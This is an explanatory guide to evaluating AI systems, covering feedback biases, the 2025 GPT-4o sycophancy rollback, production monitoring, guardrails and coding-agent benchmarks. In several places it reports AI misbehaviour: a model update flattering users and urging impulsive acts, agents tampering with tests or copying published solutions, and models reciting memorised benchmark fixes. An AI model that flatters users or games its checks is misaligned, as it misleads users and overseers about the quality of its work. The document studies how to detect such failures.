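| Rating or survey answer | The user liked or disliked the reply | Few people answer, often those with strong feelings; a pleasant reply can be wrong |
| Edit to a draft | The draft needed work | Some people edit to suit their own style; busy people send mistakes unchanged |
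| Retry | The first answer was poor | Some people want several options; others give up without retrying |
| Escalation to a person | The system could not help | Some cases should go to a person; some users can't find the option |
| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user may have left because the answer was enough |

Suppose 80% of the company's customers are satisfied, but only 5% of the satisfied customers answer the survey, compared with 15% of the dissatisfied ones. Then 57% of the answers will be positive. The company can still compare two versions if this bias affects both equally, but not if the new version changes who answers. Surveys also give small samples. In an earlier A/B test at Nubank, the sample was about 27,800 for the self-service rate and about 2,000 for tNPS, the survey measure.

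Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise an agent's satisfaction score by transferring hard cases to staff. Suppose 80 of every 100 conversations are easy, with 90% of customers satisfied, and the other 20 are hard, with 40% satisfied. If the agent handles all of them, 80% of its customers are satisfied. If it transfers the hard ones, satisfaction among its remaining customers is 90%, though its replies are no better. The self-service rate would fall from 100% to 80%, so a team should watch both measures. The self-service rate isn't enough by itself, because an agent could raise it by making it hard to reach a person.

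### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days. The update had done well in offline tests and an A/B test, but it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery. OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

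Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had not asked the testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

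OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model flattered users too much. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test might not have prevented this, because the test's measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Other measures, such as side-by-side preferences and usage, can also favor flattery. The training and the test relied on the same imperfect signal, which is similar to the problem of using a judge that shares a teacher with the product.

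OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over issues such as hallucination or personality, even if the A/B results were good. It planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

One incident doesn't show how often testers' unease is justified, since they may have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. But a team can investigate a vague doubt before deciding, by asking the testers for examples, looking for a pattern, and checking how often it occurs in both versions.

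### Scoring live traffic continuously

After the full release, the company can have its judge grade a random sample of replies every day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using the same checks on stored cases and live traffic, so that the company can investigate when the results differ. Daily grading can reveal problems that users barely react to, like the poor job matches that LinkedIn found, but not problems that the judge's criteria leave out, such as flattery.

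Rare faults are also hard to see in an overall score. If the company grades 500 replies a day and 90% pass, the margin of error is 2.6 points for one day and 1.0 point for a week. A fault affecting 0.8% of replies would lower the pass rate by less than a point, so the company probably wouldn't notice it even after a week.

#### Telling a change in inputs from a change in the system

A system's score can fall because the mix of questions has changed, even if the system hasn't become worse. Suppose the reply system handles 95% of simple questions and 70% of technical ones correctly. If 80% of messages are simple, it gets 90% right overall. If a new product brings more technical questions and the split becomes even, the overall score drops to 82.5%, though the system handles each kind of question as well as before.

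Practitioners call a gradual change of this kind drift. The system can change too, for example when a vendor updates its model or someone edits a help page. The company can compare several pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | If the inputs changed | If the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics, languages and message lengths | Usually shifts | Usually stays the same |
| Pass rate within each topic | Often stays the same | Falls in the affected topics |
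| Score on stored test cases, rerun now | Stays the same | Falls if the cases cover the fault |
| Score of an older version still in use | Falls too | Stays the same if the fault is only in the newer version |

The last row requires a holdout, a small share of traffic kept on a known version. The blog post *Testing AI Where It Actually Runs* (2025) recommends one to catch slow declines. A loss of 2% a week can look like ordinary variation, but after several weeks the gap between the holdout and the current version becomes obvious.

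None of these signs is conclusive alone. Customers may start asking harder questions about the same topics, which lowers the pass rate within each topic even though the system hasn't changed. If both versions call the same vendor's model and the vendor changes it, the holdout's score will fall too. Rerunning the stored cases can reveal that change if the tests use the same servers and settings as live traffic.

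### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4, on servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September |
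| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected how models chose tokens | Late August | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models | 4–12 September |

The first fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation often went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of requests affected was therefore a poor measure of how many people the fault reached.

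Anthropic had used benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases, but its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

The investigation was slow for other reasons too. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). User complaints also prompted Anthropic's investigation of Claude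 Code in 2026.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on its production systems, and build better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary software tests.

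That criticism is strongest for the third fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and an ordinary test could have compared those results with the exact answers. But the bug appeared only under certain conditions, so the test would have had to include them. Such a test also wouldn't have found the first fault, in which requests went to the wrong servers.

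A team can look for such faults by recording which server and software version handled each request, then comparing scores across servers and versions. A fault in a group of servers that handles 0.8% of requests barely affects the overall score, but it can clearly lower that group's score. The support company can't see its vendor's servers, but it can send the vendor the same test cases every day and watch for a decline in scores.

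### Checks that run before a reply appears

Some mistakes are too harmful to catch only later, in a sample of replies. A guardrail checks each reply before the user sees it, and can block it, replace it or send it to a person. Evaluation usually happens afterwards and doesn't change the reply, as hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* explains.

A guardrail has to be fast because the user is waiting, and it should rarely block a good reply. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* therefore advises against using a slow or inconsistent LLM judge as a guardrail in most products. A medical service may accept more false alarms than a creative-writing tool because a harmful answer that gets through can do more damage.

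Suppose 1% of the support company's 10,000 daily replies promise a visit that nobody approved. A guardrail that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 90 bad replies and 198 good ones each day. Checking the booking system before blocking a reply would prevent many of these false alarms.

Without access to such records, a guardrail can also let false claims through. Mozilla.ai, in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, found that guardrails working from text alone often approved answers they could not verify. They also gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi.

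A guardrail can hide a decline in the quality of the system's replies. If the model starts making twice as many false promises and the guardrail still catches 90% of them, customers will see only about ten more a day. The company should grade samples of replies taken before and after the guardrail, and track how many the guardrail blocks.

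## How is a coding agent tested on repository issues?

The standard method is to take a bug that developers have already fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, give the agent the bug report, and run the developers' own tests on the agent's version. An evaluator can grade hundreds of fixes this way without an LLM judge. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known benchmark of this kind.

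### One task from start to finish

Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from Python code. Someone reported that one of its extensions didn't properly format sections called "Other Parameters" when a setting named `napoleon_use_param` was on. GitHub, a code-hosting site, calls such a report an issue and a proposed code change a pull request. Sphinx's developers resolved the issue with a pull request that contained a fix and tests for it.

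Jimenez and colleagues turned this pull request into a task called sphinx-8713. They started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and processed them in five steps:

1. Keep a pull request only if the developers merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates.
2. Separate the changes to the tests from the other changes, which become the reference solution.
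3. Restore the repository to its state before the pull request, install it, add the new tests and run them.
4. Apply the reference solution and run the tests again.
5. Keep the task if everything installed and ran, and at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. Of these, 187 came from Sphinx and 850 from the web framework Django, so 37% of a SWE-bench score depends on Django alone.

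The tests that went from failing to passing, called fail-to-pass tests, check the fix. The tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check that the agent hasn't broken existing behaviour. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. They come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so an agent could break a distant part of the program without failing any of them.

Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests called a function or class that the reference solution had introduced, because nobody could have guessed its name from the issue.

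The agent receives the issue and the code, but not the new tests or the reference solution. It also doesn't receive comments posted after work on the fix began, because they might give away the answer. Today's agents work in a container, an isolated environment that holds the repository and the software it needs. The agent searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it decides it has finished. The evaluation harness then saves the agent's edits as a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

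To grade the agent's patch, the harness adds the hidden tests to a clean copy of the original code, applies the patch and runs the tests. The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and a patch that the harness can't apply scores zero.

SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this work, failed sphinx-8713. It changed the right function, but its patch always behaved as if the setting were on, whereas the developers' fix checked the setting first. The patch failed a test that generated documentation with the setting off, and it received no partial credit for changing the right function.

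### What SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro changed

Tasks drawn from real issues vary in quality. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists three problems with the original SWE-bench tasks: vague descriptions, tests that accept only one particular solution, and software that is hard to install. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to address these problems. Software developers reviewed a sample of the tasks, and the team kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. The grading rule stayed the same. Later audits found that some faulty tasks remained.

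Scores have since risen so far that SWE-bench Verified barely separates the leading models. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks. gentic.news' *Claude Fable 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving 25 of the 500 tasks unsolved. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but that explains little of the gap.

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro in 2025 to be harder than the original SWE-bench and to reduce contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some of the code is public but has licences that discourage companies from training on it, and some is start-ups' private code. The average reference solution changes about 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original.

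SWE-bench dropped tasks whose tests relied on names that the issue didn't mention. For SWE-bench Pro, people instead rewrote the issues, listed the requirements, and supplied the names that the tests use. These additions make the tests fairer, but they also give the agent a clearer specification than developers often get.

### Grading a whole machine

Many tasks people give coding agents don't end in a patch. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a goal, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine learning model. Tests then check the machine's final state.

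| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A repository just before a known fix | A machine prepared for the task |
| Instruction | A real issue | A goal written for the benchmark |
| What counts | The patch | Any files, programs or settings that the tests inspect |
| Tests | The project's own | Written for the task |

If an agent installed a missing package and then wrote a fix that needed it, the fix would fail on SWE-bench, because SWE-bench applies only the patch to the clean copy. On Terminal-Bench, the package would still be there when the tests ran.

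An agent that has controlled the machine being graded may have interfered with the tests. Version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench reduces this risk. When a test has to run the agent's code, it now does so in a separate process with limited permissions, according to Artificial Analysis. The update also corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

The first SWE-bench results already depended on the software around the model. Claude 2 couldn't search the repository, so a simple search program chose which files to show it. In almost half the tasks, the program's 27,000-token selection included none of the files that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files, it reached 5.9%. Both arrangements relied on the reference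 solution, so no real system could have used them.

The format of the answer also affected results. Claude 2 had to write the patch itself, and the evaluation software could apply only 43% of its patches. A modern agent edits the files directly, and its harness generates the patch from those edits.

Popular harnesses now seem to differ less in how many tasks they solve than in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Discounts for repeated input would usually make the gap in cost smaller than the gap in tokens.

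*Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a larger comparison by the start-up Runta, which ran five open models in 22 harness configurations on 62 command-line tasks, four times each. The 27,280 runs used 83 billion tokens, about 3 million per run. The choice of model accounted for 92.8% of the variation in cost. But for any one model, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5 times as much per task as the cheapest, and the best-value harness depended on the model.

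It is also unclear whether a model does best in its own maker's harness. Arjmandi found no clear advantage for Anthropic's harness with Claude Opus 4.8. The result was similar for OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.5, which scored 1.25 points above a neutral harness, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. The neutral harness seemed to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no usage record, so the ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those runs used.

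Published scores for the same model can therefore disagree. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts two sets of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for three Claude models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's figures are 0.9 to 3.8 points higher. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, 3.8 points is only three or four tasks, so the gap could come from chance or different computing resources as easily as from the harness.

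A score sometimes reflects the work of two models, because some agents switch to another, often less capable model when the first refuses a task on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis scores these completed attempts like any other, but also reports how often agents switch. Its rankings list each combination of agent, model and reasoning setting separately.

#### Starting every trial from the same state

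Data left over from one trial can help the agent in the next. In Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude read the version history left by earlier trials. Leftover files or a shortage of memory can also make many trials fail for the same reason, and ten such failures are little more evidence about the agent than one.

For repository tasks, the container should also hold no version history from after the starting point, because that history would include the real fix.

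A clean start takes more work when the agent operates live systems. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a start-up whose agent diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud infrastructure. To build a good test environment, the team had to simulate a group of servers, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents, and reset the whole system to a chosen moment before each trial.

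### When the test is at fault

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

A team in this position can separate the two effects. It first regrades the old harness's saved outputs with the corrected grader, which requires no new agent runs. The change in score is the effect of the grading. The team then runs the new harness with the corrected grader, and any further change is the effect of the harness, apart from noise between runs.

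Grading faults can also reverse a ranking. The research organisation METR found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic says this penalised models like Claude for following the instructions, and that models which ignored the stated goal scored better.

A defect in the harness can make a newer model look better than it is. Arize recounts how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on an evaluation of an AI data analyst and found the newer one nine points ahead. Before sending the result to the company's research team as evidence of a real gain, Buleandra read the traces. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

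Both models had used the same harness, but a defect cancels out only if it affects both models equally, so an identical set-up doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. This evaluation used database queries rather than repository issues, but the same problem could occur with any tool an agent uses.

### What traces add to the verdict

Two agents can solve the same number of tasks with very different amounts of work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, with three runs of each. The cost per solved run in this table is calculated from their figures:

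| Model | Runs solved | Total cost | Cost per solved run | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 of 63 | $75 | $1.29 | 5.4 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 63 | $120 | $2.07 | 9.7 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 of 63 | $146 | $2.56 | 6.8 min |

A pass rate alone would make the three look interchangeable, although Fable 5 cost about twice as much per solved run as Fable 5.1.

The steps in a trace can show why an agent failed and what to repair. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, each harness had its own typical failure, which was the same with both models. The main problem with Goose was faulty reasoning, while agents in OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns, and those in OpenCode got stuck in idle loops until time ran out. Since the idle loops occurred with both models, switching models would probably not fix them.

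A review of the trace can also overturn a pass. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis has another agent read the full trace of every successful attempt. The score becomes zero if the tested agent tampered with the tests or copied a published solution. An attempt still counts if the agent read a library's documentation, or if it searched for a solution, found none and worked out the answer itself.

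Code quality needs its own graders, which examine both the finished code and the trace. Anthropic's example for a task about a login fault includes tests for empty passwords, programs that scan the code for errors and security problems, and an LLM judge with written quality criteria. It also includes counts of turns, tool calls and tokens. Anthropic presents these as options, since the tests and the judge are usually enough.

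Code that passes its tests often has the faults that such graders look for, and these faults can make the code harder to change later. Orlanski examined programs by two models from early 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both wrote oversized functions that did too much.

### Where the leaderboards stand

Artificial Analysis combines three benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. Version 2.1, which dates from November 2026, has these components:

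| Component | Tasks | What the agent does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes real open-source repositories | Zero if it fails an essential check, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes jobs at the command line | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a repository's code works | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

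FrontierCode's checks are meant to show whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, which is a stricter standard than passing SWE-bench's tests. Each agent attempts every task three times, for 966 attempts in all. Attempts that crash or run out of time score zero. The three components have equal weight, so one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives these scores as of 18 November:

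| Model and harness | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

The one-point lead means little because, if the tasks' difficulty is spread evenly, each score has a margin of error of about four points. The cost difference is much clearer, since Gemini 4 Neon costs less than half as much per task as Fable 5.2. These costs are based on the prices developers pay per token. As Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* points out, many people pay for a subscription instead, and the figures leave out the cost of supervising the agent.

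Scores from different months aren't comparable, because the index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. It dropped its SWE-bench Pro component in June. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that by late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 62, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 59. Three weeks later, both agents' scores had fallen by four points, to 58 and 55, probably because version 2.1 had replaced one set of tasks and changed the grading of another.

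The total can also hide what changed in a model. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor in OpenAI's Codex harness. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes this to a 14-point drop on the repository questions, where the new model more often left out key facts. That drop alone would have lowered the index by almost five points, so the model's combined score on the other two components must have risen slightly. A company that wants an agent to write code rather than explain it might therefore prefer the new model despite its lower total.

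## When does passing the tests not mean the work is done?

Passing tests shows only that the code does what those tests check. The tests may leave out part of the request, and passing them doesn't show whether the agent worked out the fix or remembered it. They can also reject good work. In 2026, OpenAI found so many of these problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro that it stopped recommending either. Some newer benchmarks have graders that have themselves been tested, mostly private tasks, or grading based on whether a maintainer would accept the code.

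### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up a benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

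They found serious faults in at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour the issue didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't review. The selection also made it harder to find tests that were too lenient. A wrong fix can pass such tests, so o3 would usually have passed those tasks and the engineers wouldn't have reviewed them.

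#### Fixes that models remember

The real fixes for SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

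OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or issue texts. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of the issue and the fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

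The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes each model could reproduce, and a model that remembers a fix might have solved the bug without remembering it.

Later scores suggest the effect could be large. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, leaving only 25 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. One explanation is memory, and another is that a strong model can sometimes guess what the tests require from the way the project is written.

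### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 benchmark tasks that an automated filter had flagged as possibly broken. In one, AI agents inspected each task and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered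 the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise the figure.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, which affect scores differently:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests for an issue in pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so correct fixes without it fail. | Too low |
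| Underspecified prompt | An issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function. The tests cover three. | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | A bug affects both CSV and PDF exports, but the tests check only CSV. (This example is invented.) | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | Some METR tasks told agents to reach a score, but the grader required them to exceed it. | Too low for models that follow the instructions |

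The pylint and SymPy examples come from SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

These errors can combine to favour the most contaminated model, even when faulty tasks lower scores on average. A strict test lowers the score of a model that wasn't trained on the fix, but a model that has memorised the name `get_annotation` can pass.

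### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers look for more than working code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covered 95 tasks and counted any patch that failed the tests as a rejection.

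The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were human. They accepted only 68%, which shows how much reviewers' decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for variation in their decisions.

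The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margin of error implies, because METR calculated that margin as if the 68% were exact. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. Recalculating with those values gives a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which ordinary tests aren't designed to check.

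The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers greatly changes estimates of what agents can do. METR measured tasks by how long they take a person and estimated the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant getting maintainers' approval.

METR made the agents' task easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect in a patch. But each agent had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The models are more than a year old, so the gap may be different for current ones.

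### Testing the grader first

Agents sometimes pass the tests without solving the task, by exploiting a gap in the tests or by changing them. Benchmark makers can look for such gaps in advance by grading solutions they already know to be good or bad.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal's talent network. Each engineer chose a codebase they knew well and wrote a short ticket for a new change. The typical ticket has 148 words, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers were not allowed to use bugs that someone had already fixed in public.

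Every grader has to give the reference solution full marks. It also has to give zero to the untouched repository and to a patch that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks have extra control patches:

- **Alternative solutions** (35 tasks) solve the problem differently from the reference and have to pass. They reveal overly strict tests.
- **Cheating patches** (30 tasks) try to earn marks without doing the work and have to fail.
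- **Lazy patches** (42 tasks) do little or nothing and have to score low. They reveal low-coverage tests.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) describes similar checks on 100 client jobs. Its tests accepted every alternative solution and rejected a deliberately wrong solution to each job. But each wrong solution broke only one requirement, and the jobs have 512 requirements in total, so this check doesn't show whether the tests would catch violations of most of them.

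#### Partial credit with limits

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Each grader has a list of weighted criteria, typically ten, and most are automated checks. A language model judges some criteria in ten of the tasks, but those criteria make up less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

Two kinds of rule prevent a patch from offsetting a serious fault with points earned elsewhere. Failing a "blocker" caps the score, so a patch that earns 0.85 on the weighted criteria would score 0.60 if the cap were 0.60. Failing a "gate" reduces the score to zero. One gate requires the agent to leave the repository's own tests unchanged.

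Blockers or gates applied to about one in ten of the 3,495 runs. They lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points, the largest drop of any model, but didn't change the ranking. Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

The average score is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes a task. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full credit. In five attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on nine, compared with 36 and 15 for GPT-6 Astra. A team that can check several attempts might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while one that needs the agent to succeed consistently might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

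Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of the 100 tasks private to limit contamination. They also compared all 100 with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. The repositories are public, though, so the models have probably seen much of the surrounding code.

The benchmark has weaknesses too. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found hard, so the scores don't show how agents do on ordinary tickets. They also excluded and reran attempts that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. Counting those 27 as zero would have lowered Opus 5.5's score by about 3.4 points, nearly its whole lead. Although the graders passed their control patches, Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet had an independent judge check the grades on a sample of agents' runs.

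### Grading the quality of the code

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for repositories they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover code quality as well as whether the code works. A patch that fails any blocker criterion scores zero, which is stricter than ExpertCrowd-SWE's cap.

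FrontierCode combines several ways of grading:

- Ordinary tests check that the patch works.
- If a correct patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the bug.
- Limits on the files and lines that a patch may change catch unnecessary edits.
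- An LLM judge rates qualities such as readability.

The maintainers also tried to get deliberately bad solutions past their own criteria, and wrote valid alternative solutions to check whether the criteria were too rigid.

Blockers can be strict. One task asked the agent to write a function that prints warnings and to use it wherever the program prints one. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the ordinary error output for the rest. The user would see exactly the same text, but the patch failed a blocker. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function, because otherwise a later change to the function might affect only the first line.

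Another maintainer might have accepted that patch. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches their own projects had merged, so a rubric written by one expert reflects that expert's standard as well as the project's.

#### When is an unstated requirement fair?

OpenAI treats unstated requirements as a fault in a benchmark only when an agent couldn't reasonably infer them, so its position is closer than it seems to that of FrontierCode, which includes unstated requirements on purpose. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from the pylint issue. But if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and a related part has the same fault, a careful developer would fix both. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives this as an example of the "thoroughness" that the current version tests.

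Deciding whether a requirement can be inferred still takes judgement. Benchmark makers can test their judgement by asking developers who haven't seen the criteria to do the task. Cognition's researchers did this for a random subset of the original tasks.

The current version also has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 19.3%, down from 43.9%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, often because reviewers found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases. Whether a project merged a patch is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the patch is correct.

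A FrontierCode score is usually lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, and never higher, because a patch that passes every blocker can still lose marks for style. Cognition reported both figures for earlier versions of the benchmark, but the chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the score.

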